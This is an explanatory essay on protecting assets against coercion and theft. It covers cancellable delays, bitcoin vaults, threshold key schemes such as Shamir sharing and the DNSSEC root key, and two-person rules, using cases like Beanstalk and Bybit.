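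Besides open safes, Ontario's investigators found override codes, delays of less than five minutes, missing signs, and narcotics left on counters or in drawers, according to the Ontario College of Pharmacists' *Practice Insight*. Some managers had falsely declared that they had installed a safe. The College relied on pharmacies' own reports when it announced in April 2024 that all of Ontario's roughly 4,900 pharmacies used the safes. It now also makes random unannounced visits, which can catch a false declaration but will often miss a safe that staff leave open only when they're busy.

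## Cancellable delays on payments, accounts and digital assets

A cancellable delay lets someone elsewhere stop an action before it takes effect. A time-delay safe gives the police a few more minutes to reach a pharmacy, but it still opens for whoever is there when the timer ends. With a cancellable payment, the system notifies other people after the authorizer approves it, and any of them can cancel it before the money moves. A coercer who waits out the delay can still get nothing if one of those people is out of his reach.

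### How long the delay must be

A cancellable delay works only if

*D* > *N* + *J* + *X*

where *D* is the delay, *N* the time before a canceller notices the request, *J* the time needed to judge whether it is genuine, and *X* the time the cancellation takes. Suppose a coercer forces a finance director to approve a transfer at ten on a Friday night. The times below are invented.

| Who can cancel | *N* | *J* | *X* | Total | 24-hour delay | 48-hour delay |
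|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colleague who is awake and gets an alert | 0.5 h | 3 h | 0.5 h | 4 h | In time | In time |
| Colleague who sees the alert at eight on Saturday | 10 h | 3 h | 0.5 h | 13.5 h | In time | In time |
| Same colleague, who must fetch a key from a bank on Monday at ten | 10 h | 3 h | 47 h | 60 h | Too late | Too late |
| Office that checks its requests on Monday at nine | 59 h | 3 h | 0.5 h | 62.5 h | Too late | Too late |

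The office could lengthen the delay to three days, but every legitimate payment would also take three days. Sending an alert to someone on duty at weekends protects the money better and causes less disruption.

### Apple's Stolen Device Protection

Apple's *About Stolen Device Protection for iPhone* describes a one-hour delay aimed at thieves who have both a phone and its passcode. Away from places the phone recognizes as familiar, changing a critical setting takes three steps:

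1. The user scans a face or fingerprint. The passcode is not enough.
2. The phone makes the user wait an hour.
3. The user scans again, and the phone allows the change.

The one-hour delay applies to changing the Apple Account password or the phone's passcode, adding a face or fingerprint, and turning off the protection. During that hour, the owner can use another device to mark the phone as lost and secure the account.

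Someone who steals the phone and runs can't pass either scan. A coercer who keeps the owner with him can pass both, but he has to hold her for an hour. He may not need to, because many valuable actions require a scan but no wait. For example, he can hold the phone up to her face and immediately use her saved passwords, including those for her bank, or send money through Apple Cash.

By default, the extra steps don't apply in familiar places, which usually include the owner's home and workplace. A burglar who threatens her at home faces no delay, and neither does an abusive partner who lives there and knows the passcode. F-Secure's *iPhone's Stolen Device Protection tested* warns that the phone may also end a delay early if it detects that it is back in a familiar place, so a coercer could try driving the owner home. She can prevent this by choosing the "Always" setting, which requires the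 delay everywhere.

The exemption spares owners considerable trouble. USNH's *Security Delays with Stolen Device Protection*, a university IT guide, warns that the delay prevents staff at its walk-in help desks from troubleshooting a phone properly. Stolen Device Protection is available on iPhones with iOS 17.3 or later, and Apple says it may be on by default.

### Withdrawal delays at exchanges and banks

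Coinbase, a US cryptocurrency exchange, offered vaults with a 48-hour withdrawal delay. The holder of an individual vault had to use two email addresses to approve each withdrawal. The 48 hours began only after both approvals, according to Coinbase's *Why is my vault withdrawal pending*. A group vault needed approval from two of three people or three of five, according to Coinbase's *Setting up a vault*. Cancellations took effect immediately.

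The second email address helps against a coercer only if it belongs to someone other than the customer. A customer who controls both addresses can be forced to approve twice, and the warning messages go only to them, when they already know what is happening.

Coinbase is now phasing these vaults out, and customers can't create new ones or add to old ones. Coinbase's *Vaults* says the company is moving the balances into customers' main accounts, where settings called "transfer protection" can require a delay, several approvers or both. The old settings carry over automatically for balances of at least $10,000, and for balances of at least $1,000 if the vault held most of the customer's portfolio. Other customers have to set up transfer protection themselves, so those who ignore Coinbase's messages could end up with no delay.

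Coinbase didn't let customers change a vault's delay after creating it, but they can change transfer protection at any time, "subject to existing settings". That may mean a customer must wait out the old delay before a shorter one applies, in which case a coercer gains nothing by demanding the change. If the change takes effect at once, he will demand it before the transfer. Singapore's compulsory savings scheme makes members wait 12 hours after raising their online withdrawal limit above $2,000 a day, according to CPF Board's *What should I do if I need to withdraw more*.

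Transfer protection also lets customers delay only transfers above a chosen amount. This makes small payments easier, but a coercer could split a large transfer into small ones unless the exchange applies the limit to their total.

Other companies advertise delays specifically as protection against coercion. Xapo Bank's *Why is there a 48-hour delay?* says customers can cancel a bitcoin withdrawal during the wait if someone has forced them to make it. SwissBorg lets customers delay all outgoing transfers by 1 to 90 days while still trading in its app. Cryptoast's *SwissBorg dévoile Withdrawal Protection*, a promotional article, claims that even SwissBorg's support staff can't shorten the wait, which, if true, means a coercer couldn't speed up a transfer by making the customer phone them.

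In both cases the customer may be the only person watching. XBTO's *How Withdrawals Work from Vault Custody Accounts* describes a 24-hour wait in which customers can cancel through their account or by contacting support. A hostage may be unable to do either. Onramp, a bitcoin custody company, involves other people before it approves a withdrawal. Its *What is the withdrawal process from my Multi-Institution Vault?* explains that the customer books a recorded video call, a separate team reviews the recording, and two other companies also take part. A reviewer might notice that the customer is frightened, but Onramp describes the call as a check on identity and withdrawal details, and a coercer can stand off camera.

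### Bitcoin vaults with a recovery key

A delay run by a company depends on its staff and computers, while an on-chain vault relies on rules that every computer on the bitcoin network enforces. Normally, anyone with the key to some bitcoin can send it anywhere at once. In *Bitcoin Covenants*, Möser, Eyal and Sirer proposed limiting what later transactions can do with the coins. They took the name from property law, where a covenant restricts how an owner may use land.

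Hacking Distributed's *How to Implement Secure Bitcoin Vaults* (2016) describes a vault with two keys. The vault key starts a withdrawal, which completes only after a delay the owner chose when creating the vault, such as 24 hours. During the delay, the owner can use the recovery key to take the coins back. The article argues that thieves are less likely to steal a key if they know they won't get away with the money.

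O'Beirne and Sanders (2023), in *OP_VAULT*, turned the idea into a detailed proposal for new bitcoin instructions:

1. The owner places coins in the vault and fixes the delay and the recovery destination.
2. To withdraw, she uses her everyday key to publish a "trigger" transaction that commits the coins to a particular destination.
3. After the delay, another transaction can send them to that destination and nowhere else.
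4. Until the network confirms that last transaction, a recovery transaction can send the coins to the recovery destination instead.

The owner's phone can monitor the public ledger and warn her when a withdrawal begins, and other people can monitor it too. At Bybit, where the signers approved a transaction on a falsified screen, such a delay would have given someone with a separate device time to check where the money was going.

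O'Beirne and Sanders suggest keeping the recovery key somewhere very secure, perhaps only on paper or divided among devices in different places. Fetching such a key could take days, but cancelling doesn't require it. The vault already fixes the recovery destination, so the owner can let a watcher send the coins there without that key. The network still has to confirm the recovery before the delay ends, which may be difficult if the delay is short and many people are competing to get transactions through.

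O'Beirne and Sanders also describe a defence against the "$5 wrench attack". The owner sets a withdrawal delay of, say, a week and adds a longer time lock to the recovery destination. Without the longer lock, a coercer could make her send the coins to recovery and then hand them over immediately. If the recovery lock lasts 30 days and a relative cancels the withdrawal on the second day, the coins can't move again until about day 32.

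The owner can prove all this to the coercer from the vault's published rules, whereas the Northfield robbers had only Heywood's word. But the coercer has to understand the proof, and he may not have the patience to listen.

Bitcoin Optech notes that most vault designs also let the owner destroy the money to stop a thief from profiting. This may deter a thief who has copied the keys remotely, but it is dangerous when a coercer is holding a hostage, because he may blame the hostage for the loss.

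The OP_VAULT proposal is now closed. O'Beirne (2025), in *Withdrawing OP_VAULT (BIP-345)*, wrote that a more general instruction, OP_CHECKCONTRACTVERIFY, had essentially replaced it and could be used to build the same vaults. Bitcoin Wiki's *OP VAULT* lists BIP 443, the proposal for that instruction, as the replacement. Adding either instruction would require changing bitcoin's shared rules.

Some vaults work without that change, as OpenSats' *Vaults* explains. The owner signs the permitted transactions in advance with a temporary key, then deletes the key so nobody can sign any others. She must fix the amounts beforehand, keep the signed transactions safe for as long as the vault exists, and never reuse a vault address, or she may lose coins. Casa's *Why bitcoin needs covenants* calls this much advance signing impractical for most users, especially those who keep several keys in different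 places.

### Why cancelling should be easier than approving

In most of these designs, approving is slow and may need several people, but one person can cancel quickly. A wrongful approval may lose everything, whereas a wrongful cancellation usually only causes a delay before the authorizer can try again.

As an invented example, suppose each canceller has a 50% chance of stopping a forced payment in time and a 2% chance of stopping an honest one by mistake. If the cancellers act independently and any one of them can cancel a payment, these are the results.

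| Number of cancellers | Forced payments stopped | Honest payments stopped by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 5.9% |
| 5 | 96.9% | 9.6% |

Five cancellers are much better than one only if they don't all share a weakness. If they all live in one house or rely on the same alert system, a coercer may be able to stop them all from cancelling.

Blocking a payment is easier for a coercer, because he needs to threaten only one canceller. Designers can limit the damage by letting a canceller return the money to a safe place but not redirect it. A canceller who could choose the destination would need the same protection as an authorizer. If one person keeps cancelling honest payments, a larger group should be able to remove them, but only after a delay. Otherwise a coercer would force the group to remove the canceller first.

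### How the Beanstalk thief used an emergency route

Beanstalk was a cryptocurrency project whose token holders voted on changes to the program that held users' money. Approved changes normally had to wait seven days, according to LancerShield's *Beanstalk Flash Loan Governance Exploit*. An emergency function, emergencyCommit, let a two-thirds majority make a change after one day.

CertiK's *Revisiting Beanstalk Farms Exploit* describes how the attacker filed a proposal to transfer the project's assets, then waited out the 24-hour delay. On 17 April 2022 the attacker took out a flash loan, which the borrower must repay within the same transaction, and used it to buy 79% of the votes, according to Halborn's *Explained*. The attacker then passed the proposal, took the assets and repaid the loan. The project lost roughly $181 million, of which the attacker kept $76 million. Beanstalk Farms'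 *Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (2022), the developers' statement, puts the theft at about $77 million.

The attack involved no threats, but a coercer could exploit the same weaknesses. The emergency route cut the time for spotting the proposal from 168 hours to 24. The wait also came before the decisive votes, so the proposal was public that day but didn't yet have the support to pass. If the 24-hour wait had started after the vote, a flash loan couldn't have funded the attack, because the attacker would have had to repay it before the proposal took effect.

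After the theft, Beanstalk's developers shut off voting and paused the project. They apparently could have stopped the proposal during the 24-hour delay, but they didn't recognize the danger in time. A longer delay would have given them a better chance, but only if someone was reading the proposals.

An emergency function is safer if it can only stop things. Beanstalk's emergency function let people with enough votes spend money sooner, which gave an attacker a reason to use it. Projects that need to act quickly could limit the emergency function to a short list of harmless actions, such as suspending withdrawals.

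The software that imposes a delay can also be faulty. OpenZeppelin's *TimelockController Vulnerability Post-mortem* reports that an outside researcher found a critical flaw in a widely available program for delaying transactions. OpenZeppelin believes that no money was at risk in the critical cases.

### Holding a victim through the wait

If nobody cancels, a coercer can simply wait with the victim. Return to the invented gang that is after $1 million, with an 80% chance of success, a 10% chance of capture and $50,000 in costs. Suppose that holding the victim adds a 1% risk of capture each hour. After *h* hours, the chance of capture is

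*c* = 1 − 0.9 × 0.99ʰ

With a 24-hour delay, this chance is about 29%, and the gang still expects to gain about $164,000. With a 48-hour delay, it is 44%, and the gang expects to lose about $139,000. If the prize were $10 million, the gang would expect a profit even if capture were certain, as long as its chance of getting the money stayed at 80%. A longer delay can't deter that gang unless it also gives someone a better chance to cancel.

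A blackmailer doesn't have to hold anyone captive, so a longer delay barely raises his risk. He can also order the victim to reassure anyone who asks about the payment, so a canceller who phones the victim may hear that everything is fine. SOE had a similar problem when its questions to Jordaan went through his captors. An agreed code word would help, or the canceller could insist on meeting the victim in person before letting an unusual payment go ahead.

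Cancelling immediately may endanger the hostage by showing the coercer that someone has raised the alarm. If the delay has 20 hours left and cancelling takes one, the canceller can call the police first and leave the payment pending. Waiting is safer for the hostage only if the canceller doesn't miss the deadline, so anyone who might face this choice should agree with the police or the company on the latest time to cancel.

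### Payment delays at UK banks

UK banks can themselves delay a payment that looks suspicious. Before the rules changed, they generally had to carry out a valid order even if they had warned the customer about possible fraud (Evans and Patel, *Amendments to the Payment Services Regulations to combat Authorised Push Payment Fraud*, 2024). Since 30 October 2024, they have been able to delay such payments for up to 72 more hours (Lewis Silkin, *UK government makes regulations to give banks power to delay and investigate*, 2024).

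The rules target authorised push payment fraud, in which a fraudster tricks someone into sending money. *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024), from the UK's financial regulator, the FCA, sets out the procedure. If a customer orders a payment on a Monday in an ordinary working week, the bank has until the end of Tuesday to establish reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the customer. By then, it must also tell the customer about the delay and, normally, the reason for it. It can hold the payment until the end of Friday, but only while it contacts the customer, the police or others who can help it decide.

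A bank can't delay a payment just because it is unusual, and it must release the money as soon as it establishes that the payment should go ahead. It must also cover any interest and charges that the delay causes the customer. These limits protect legitimate payments, but they mean the bank must decide based on what it can find out in a few days.

The FCA's guidance deals with deception and doesn't discuss customers under threat. A forced payment might still raise suspicion of dishonesty, but the bank would probably call the customer first, and the coercer may be beside her. Even a deceived customer may defend the payment. Respondents to the FCA's consultation warned that someone who trusts a fraudster may go to another bank if the first one refuses. The rules allow banks to try to dissuade customers from doing so.

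The FCA published its guidance about three weeks after the rules took effect, too early to report results. It told banks to record why they delayed each payment, for how long, and whether the payment eventually went ahead. It also planned to collect data from firms before designing a permanent monitoring system. The banks' records could show how often they delay honest payments. It would be harder to count the frauds that the delays prevent, since some victims may have sent the money another way.

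### Evidence on theft and coercion

Apple, Coinbase, Xapo Bank and XBTO explain how their delays work, but their descriptions include no figures on how many thefts or forced transfers the delays have stopped. O'Beirne and Sanders base their case for on-chain vaults on how the vaults work, without data from owners who faced threats. The strongest measurements of any delay come from pharmacy safes, where robbers have to wait in the shop. Those measurements don't cover cases where a coercer can hold someone in a private house for two days.

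Recorded physical attacks on cryptocurrency owners rose 75% in 2025, according to a Bloomberg report cited in TechRadar's *Forget a simple mugging*. Antipov (2026) reports in *Криптография бессильна перед насилием* that criminals had made more than $30 million from such attacks in 2026 by August. These figures don't separate owners who had a delay in place from owners who didn't, so they don't show that delays fail.

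An exchange could use its own records to compare customers who choose a delay with those who don't, but the customers who choose one may already be richer or better known to criminals. For a fairer comparison, the exchange could turn the delay on for randomly chosen customers and count the forced transfers in each group. Forced transfers are rare, so the exchange would need very many customers, and coercers would have to know about the delay before it could deter them.

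## Splitting authority among key holders in different places

A cancellable delay lets other people stop an act that one person has already approved, while a threshold scheme requires at least *t* of *n* key holders to approve the act before it can happen. If the holders live in different cities, a coercer who has one of them at gunpoint still has to reach others.

### Shamir's secret sharing

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) begins with a textbook puzzle. Eleven scientists want to lock up their documents so that any six of them can open the cabinet but no five can. With ordinary locks, the cabinet needs a separate lock for each of the 462 possible groups of five, one that nobody in that group can open, and each scientist has to carry 252 keys. Shamir's method gives each scientist a single number instead.

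In the simplest case, any two holders can recover the secret. The secret is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each holder gets one point on the line. Two holders can find the line from their points, but one holder can't because infinitely many lines pass through a single point.

Shamir does the arithmetic with remainders, so that a single point doesn't even narrow the range. Suppose the numbers run from 0 to 10 and then start again at 0, like hours on a clock. The secret is 7, and the person setting up the scheme picks a slope of 3 at random:

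*y* = 7 + 3*x* (mod 11)

| Holder | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 + 3 = 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 7 + 6 = 13 | 2 |
| 3 | 7 + 9 = 16 | 5 |

Holders 1 and 2 can recover the secret together. The step from holder 1's share, 10, to holder 2's share, 2, is −8, which is the same as +3 on this clock, so the slope is 3. Subtracting the slope from holder 1's share gives the secret, 10 − 3 = 7.

Holder 1's share reveals only that the secret and the slope add up to 10. The secret could be 0 with a slope of 10, 1 with a slope of 9, and so on. Each of the eleven possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and because the slope was random, all eleven remain equally likely. A coercer who forces holder 1 to hand over his share therefore learns nothing about the secret. Real schemes use far larger numbers, and for a higher threshold they replace the line with a curve that takes *t* points to determine.

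The scheme is public, so a holder can show a coercer why one share is useless on its own. Schelling recommended being visibly unable to comply in this way.

Shamir also shows how to issue new shares without changing the secret. Old shares don't combine with new ones, which helps against a coercer who obtains one share this year and another the next. Another variation gives important people extra shares. In Shamir's example, a company needs three shares to sign a check, and its president holds three, each vice-president two and each other executive one. This is convenient, but it means a coercer can get a check signed by forcing the president alone.

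### Combining shares or collecting signatures

In Shamir's example, each executive carries a magnetic card holding one share of the company's signing key. When three of them insert their cards, a machine rebuilds the key, signs the check and destroys the key. The whole key is briefly in one place, so someone who had tampered with the machine could keep a copy and sign checks afterwards without any of the executives.

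In a multi-signature cryptocurrency wallet, each holder signs the same transaction with a different key. The network carries out the transaction only if it has enough valid signatures. The holders never bring their keys together, so no machine can copy all of them at once, and the holders can stay in different countries.

Key holders who never meet can't see whether a colleague is under threat. They also have to trust what their screens show about the transaction. Meeting in a guarded room makes it easier to check both the colleagues and the transaction, but it brings everyone to the same place.

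### The odds of coercing a quorum

Suppose five people hold keys, any three can act, and a coercer has a 10% chance of forcing each one. These are invented figures for holders who are hard to reach; the gang in the earlier payoff table had an 80% chance with each. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least three holders give in is

10(0.1)³(0.9)² + 5(0.1)⁴(0.9) + (0.1)⁵ = 0.00856

or about 0.9%. The three terms are the chances that exactly three, four and five give in.

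Now add a 2% chance of a common cause, something that reaches all five holders together. The total becomes

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.00856 ≈ 0.028

The coercer's chance of success has more than tripled, and most of it now comes from the common cause. The table repeats the calculation for other thresholds. Its last column shows the chance that the owners can't use the system if each holder is independently unavailable 10% of the time.

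| Holders needed out of five | Coerced, independent attempts | Coerced, with 2% common cause | Owners locked out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 42% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 8.1% | 10% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 2.8% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 0.05% | 2.0% | 8.1% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 2.0% | 41% |

Raising the threshold from three to four greatly reduces the risk in the second column, but only from 2.8% to 2.0% when the common cause is included. It also makes lockouts about nine times as likely. The designer would do better to keep the threshold at three and look for the common cause. Cutting its probability from 2% to 0.5% would reduce the total risk to about 1.4% without making lockouts more likely.

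A higher threshold also makes it easier for a coercer to block an act. If three of five holders must approve, he has to make three refuse, but if four must approve, he needs only two refusals. Shamir thought designers should set this blocking power deliberately, since a group in which every member has a veto can become paralysed.

### Who can use the internet's root key

The domain name system translates names such as example.org into numerical addresses. An extension called DNSSEC adds digital signatures so that computers can detect forged answers, and the chain of signatures starts from a single root key. IANA, which runs the root key under contract from the internet naming body ICANN, keeps copies at two guarded sites, one in El Segundo, California, and the other in Culpeper, Virginia. *Rescheduling Root KSK Ceremony 40* (Davies, 2020) describes the Culpeper site as a complete replica.

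Each site has seven "crypto officers", and IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of the seven to activate the key. They must come from separate organizations with no ties to ICANN, to its subsidiary that operates the key, or to Verisign, the company that runs the keys for day-to-day signing. The officers normally gather four times a year for a ceremony:

1. At least three officers use their own keys to open safe deposit boxes inside the site and take out their credentials.
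2. They insert the credentials one at a time into a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant computer that holds the root key.
3. The module signs the working keys for the next three months.
4. Staff shut the module down, which deactivates the root key. Enough officers must stay in the room until then.

The policy sets the same PIN, 11223344, for every smartcard and publishes it, so torturing an officer for her PIN would be pointless. A coercer who threatened three officers at home would get three keys to boxes inside a guarded building, but he would still have to get in and use the equipment there.

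The second site keeps the system going if the first fails, but it also gives a coercer another group to try. If he had a hypothetical 10% chance of coercing each officer, he would have a 2.6% chance of getting three of the seven at one site and about a 5.1% chance of succeeding at either site. Vault makers accepted a similar tradeoff when they fitted a second clock to their time locks.

Seven other people hold recovery shares, and any five of them can together rebuild the key that protects the backups. IANA stores the backups at the sites, so five shares alone aren't enough to obtain the root key. Each holder has to prove once a year that they still have their share. The policy also calls for emergency procedures in case too few people can attend a ceremony, and these were needed in 2020.

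### A broken safe and a pandemic

On 11 February 2020, the day before a ceremony in El Segundo, staff doing routine maintenance found they couldn't open one of the safes. The ceremony could not go ahead without the safe's contents, which IANA's *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020) said were in no danger.

Staff considered moving to Virginia, then sent for a locksmith to drill the safe, the manufacturer's remedy for such a failure. According to APNIC's *Drilling for the KSK* (2020), a first-hand account, the job should have taken a few hours but took two days. The ceremony took place on the evening of Saturday 15 February. It can go ahead with any four of the seven officers absent, but all seven depended on that safe.

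Drilling was an override, but it would have suited a coercer poorly because it took two days and many people knew about it. The pandemic led to an override that would have suited a coercer better.

By March 2020, officers couldn't travel. *Coronavirus could cause “high risk of widespread outages”, ICANN says* (Murphy, 2020) reports that ICANN's board feared serious disruption from July if it couldn't bring enough people together. IANA proposed that officers send their box keys in advance, or that staff drill the boxes open. Myasoedov (2020) objected on a mailing list that using the credentials without the officers would "shatter confidence" in the arrangement.

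ICANN still held the April ceremony, but moved it from Virginia to California and cut attendance to a minimum. Staff stood in for four officers who had sent in their keys, according to Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony* (2020). They produced nine months of signatures instead of three to delay the next gathering, and The Register (2020) reports that the board approved the plan. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies* lists another nine-month signing in February 2021, with no further ceremony until October.

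The network kept running, but the requirement for outsiders had largely lapsed for that ceremony. A coercer no longer needed to reach officers in several countries, because employees in one building had a quorum of box keys. The nine months of signatures also had to be stored safely. IANA's current policy allows extra signing in a disaster, but only if both organizations that sign the root consent and their executives approve. IANA must hold back the extra signatures until they are nearly due.

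The delay in changing the root key lasted longer. IANA aims to replace it about every three years, but the key that entered service in October 2018 stayed in use for eight. According to a timeline published by the network operators' group NOG.FI, a change planned for 2021 slipped because officers couldn't travel. IANA generated a new key in 2023 but abandoned it when the hardware reached the end of its life, then generated another in April 2024.

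That key, KSK-2024, has signed the root since 11 October 2026, according to IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers*. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026) relays ICANN's announcement four days later that the change had gone to plan, although ICANN was assessing reports that some systems had been affected. Computers will still trust the old key until IANA revokes it, which is planned for 11 January 2027, so it must be guarded until then.

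### Launch votes for Minuteman missiles

Minuteman III, the land-based US nuclear missile, combines a quorum with a veto. Much of the detail is secret, and public accounts may be incomplete or out of date. According to them, five underground launch control centres, miles apart, share control of a squadron of 50 missiles. The two officers in a centre turn their keys together to cast one launch vote, and votes from two centres launch the missiles. The crews also need codes that come with an order from higher command, so a coercer who controlled two centres would still need those codes.

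A single vote instead starts a timer, and the missiles launch when it runs out unless another centre sends a command to inhibit the launch. The designers had to allow for an attack that left only one centre working. If the other centres are intact, any of them can stop a launch that a lone crew has started without authority.

Beanstalk's emergency route was faster than its normal one, which is why the thief used it. In the Minuteman system, a single launch vote takes effect more slowly than two, which gives everyone else time to object. An emergency route that is slower than the normal one and leaves time for objections is much less attractive to a coercer.

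Suppose a coerced crew casts one vote and each of the other four centres has a 90% chance of inhibiting it in time. If they act independently, all four fail only once in 10,000 attempts. But they can inhibit the launch only if they know about it and their commands get through. If there is also a 2% chance that one fault cuts off all four, the vote succeeds about once in 50 attempts. These figures are invented, but they show how a fault in the links between centres can greatly weaken a veto that several of them hold.

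### Three signers and one false display at Bybit

Thieves stole $1.5 billion from Bybit on 21 February 2025, in the largest cryptocurrency theft on record. The exchange's offline wallet required at least three signatures, and staff thought they were approving a routine transfer from it to a wallet the exchange used more often.

The thieves hadn't compromised the signers' keys. Bybit's staff coordinated their signatures through a website run by another company, Safe{Wallet}. Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* describes how attackers tricked one of that company's developers earlier in the month and took over his workstation. They stole temporary login tokens that let them bypass the extra login checks on the company's cloud account, worked during his normal hours to avoid notice, and then altered the website's code.

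Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, reconstructed what the altered code did:

1. It checked whether the wallet belonged to Bybit. For all other customers the site worked normally.
2. When a Bybit signer approved a transfer, it saved the real details and sent a different instruction to the signer's wallet.
3. After the signer had signed, it put the real details back beside the tampered signature, so the next signer also saw an ordinary transfer.

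The substituted instruction replaced the program that controlled the wallet with the attackers' own, though it looked like a transfer of zero tokens. The attackers then emptied the wallet.

Rivas and colleagues don't say where the signers were, but the theft would have worked however far apart they were, because they all relied on the same website to see what they were signing. Distance makes it harder to threaten several people at once, but it doesn't give them separate sources of information.

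Each signer had another chance to notice, since the wallet software or device that produces a signature can display the instruction it received. But the important part was a string of code that few people could read, and Bybit had approved a similar, legitimate transaction in January. Rivas and colleagues conclude that the signers approved the data without checking it carefully, and advise designers to assume people will do this.

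Suppose each signer has a 10% chance of spotting a false instruction, and one refusal is enough to stop it. Three signers would all miss it 73% of the time, and five would all miss it 59% of the time. If the company instead gave three signers a readable display from an independent source, and each then had an 80% chance of spotting a false instruction, all three would miss it less than 1% of the time. These odds are invented too, but improving what the signers can see does more than adding signers.

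Rivas and colleagues suggest a simpler wallet that can make only ordinary transfers, so that devices can display them in plain language. They also suggest an internal service that checks each transaction against a set of rules before it goes ahead. The Wilson Center recommends simulating a transaction to see where the money would go, and delaying large withdrawals.

Nobody threatened the signers, but a coercer could have used the same route. If one developer can change what every signer sees, a gang can threaten that developer instead of kidnapping three signers in three countries. A designer counting potential targets has to include the people who maintain the display, issue the keys or choose the holders, even if they never approve anything themselves.

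### Threats that reach several holders

A coercer who threatens key holders one after another runs the risk that each one he leaves will warn someone. Suppose he needs three approvals, and each holder has a 50% chance of warning someone before the coercer gets the next approval. He succeeds only if the first two holders both keep quiet, which happens 25% of the time. A single warning protects the system only if somebody has the power to suspend it, so the holders need to agree beforehand on who that is.

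Threatening all three at once removes this risk, but it takes three teams, which raises the cost *k* and adds gang members who might talk or make a mistake. Distance helps most here, particularly against ordinary robbers, who may struggle to organize even one kidnapping. It is much less likely to hinder a government or a large criminal organization.

Threatening holders' families takes less effort than coercing each holder in person, because a coercer can send the same message to five people in five countries in an afternoon. The families might also live near one another, or their children might attend the same school, even when the holders work far apart. In the quorum calculation, such a threat belongs with the 2% that reaches everyone, unless the coercer can't find some holders' relatives.

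A coercer first has to know who the key holders are. For the root key, IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists every officer's name, country and role. IANA publishes these details to build confidence that no single company or government controls the key. The seven officers at each site come from seven different countries, which makes it hard to threaten several of them at home at once. But IANA also publishes the dates of the ceremonies, and the officers travel to the same site for them, so security on those journeys matters as much as the distance between their homes.

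Keeping the holders' names secret would make them harder to find, although colleagues, former holders and anyone who can read the organization's records would still know who they are. It would also prevent outsiders from checking whether two supposedly independent holders work for the same employer.

A system can also publish a large pool of holders and choose at random which of them must approve each act. With three names drawn from a pool of 20, there are 1,140 possible groups, so a coercer who has already forced three people has a 1 in 1,140 chance of holding the right three. Schelling saw the same advantage in pairing watchmen at random. Shamir's shares can't enforce the draw by themselves, because any three of them recover the secret. The system would have to check that the signatures came from the three people drawn. The draw also has to come shortly before the act, because a coercer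 who learns the names a week early needs to threaten only those three people.

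## No-lone zones and two-person presence rules

People under a two-person rule work in the same place, unlike key holders in different cities, so each can watch the other. The US military applies the rule to nuclear weapons and secret codes. Intelligence agencies, airlines and hospitals have tried versions of it with mixed results.

### The US Air Force rule

The current rule is in the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020), revised in April 2022. It replaced a separate 2013 instruction, and storage rules that the U.S. Air Force (2024) issued in December still refer to it.

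A team consists of at least two people whom their commander has authorized. Each of them must:

- hold a certificate of reliability from a program that screens and monitors people who work with nuclear weapons
- know the safety and security requirements of the task
- be able to detect a wrong act promptly
- have completed the relevant training
- have an assignment to that particular task.

If either person sees a wrong step, he must act at once to stop it and then report it. The pair must keep watching until another team relieves them or they have secured the weapon.

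The third condition is the hardest to meet. A guard with no technical training can stand beside a technician all day without knowing whether she has connected the right cable. So an unqualified visitor may enter only when escorted by a full two-person team whose members can recognize a wrong act. Two people who both have only interim certification can't form a team, and the person controlling the entrance can't pair up with someone inside.

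The Air Force also excludes people with "Sigma 14" access from any team that could reach a weapon, because that access covers information about how someone might set one off without authority.

The wording has become more modest. The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) aimed to ensure that a lone individual "cannot" perform an unauthorized act. The current aim is to "minimize and detect opportunities" for such an act, which is more realistic because a person can sometimes do damage faster than a partner can react.

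### Why an opportunity counts as a violation

NIST's *no-lone zone (NLZ)*, a US government glossary entry, requires the people in a no-lone zone to have clearance and to stay within sight of each other. The Air Force counts a violation if a lone person in such a zone has had the opportunity to tamper with a weapon or a critical component. If one technician goes to fetch a tool and leaves the other beside an open weapon for two minutes, they must report it even if the one left behind never touched anything.

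Tampering may leave no visible trace, so an inspector who finds nothing wrong can't be sure that nothing happened. Counting opportunities to tamper also lets commanders notice when a team becomes careless, before anyone exploits it. And if someone has coerced the technician, the report doesn't depend on her confession.

The Air Force is less strict than the glossary about keeping people in sight. A momentary breach doesn't count if nobody could have done anything wrong during it. Team members may briefly lose sight of each other when constant observation is unsafe or physically impossible. In a group of three or more, one person may use a lavatory inside the zone if it gives no access to the weapon and the others know where he is.

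Pharmacies advertise their time-delay safes, but the Air Force bans external signs on areas that require two people and marks them only at entry points inside. An external sign would show an attacker where to look. The rule itself is public, so a coercer can learn that coercing one airman isn't enough without learning which buildings contain these areas.

The U.S. Air Force's current instruction, first issued in March 2020, originally made a breach by military personnel an offence under Article 92 of the military's criminal code. The 2022 revision dropped that wording, but compliance is still mandatory. Under the 2020 text, an improperly stored critical component loses its certification unless investigators rule out tampering.

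### Emergencies and maintenance

The Air Force allows a person to be alone when the safety rules for a particular weapon permit it, or when an emergency immediately threatens people's safety or the weapon's security. War exercises don't count as emergencies, and the unit must report every use of the exception. A coercer might fake an emergency to get an accomplice or a frightened victim alone with a weapon. The report would lead to questions afterwards but wouldn't stop him at the time.

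A more elaborate exception covers maintenance at a missile launch control centre. The crew first removes all the critical components, and then one qualified person may watch the service lift door alone. The door has two combination locks, and nobody may know both combinations. There are two ways to divide them:

1. The person watching the door knows one combination and the maintenance team knows the other. The team also puts a numbered seal on the door and checks the number with people at another site. It gets its seals daily, and nobody may keep spares on site.
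2. The person watching the door knows neither combination, and members of the maintenance team divide them.

In both cases, divided knowledge provides some of the protection that a second person watching would otherwise provide. The cashier at Northampton had the same protection until the bank's directors gave him the other half of his combination. The Air Force instruction forbids giving one person both halves for as long as the maintenance lasts.

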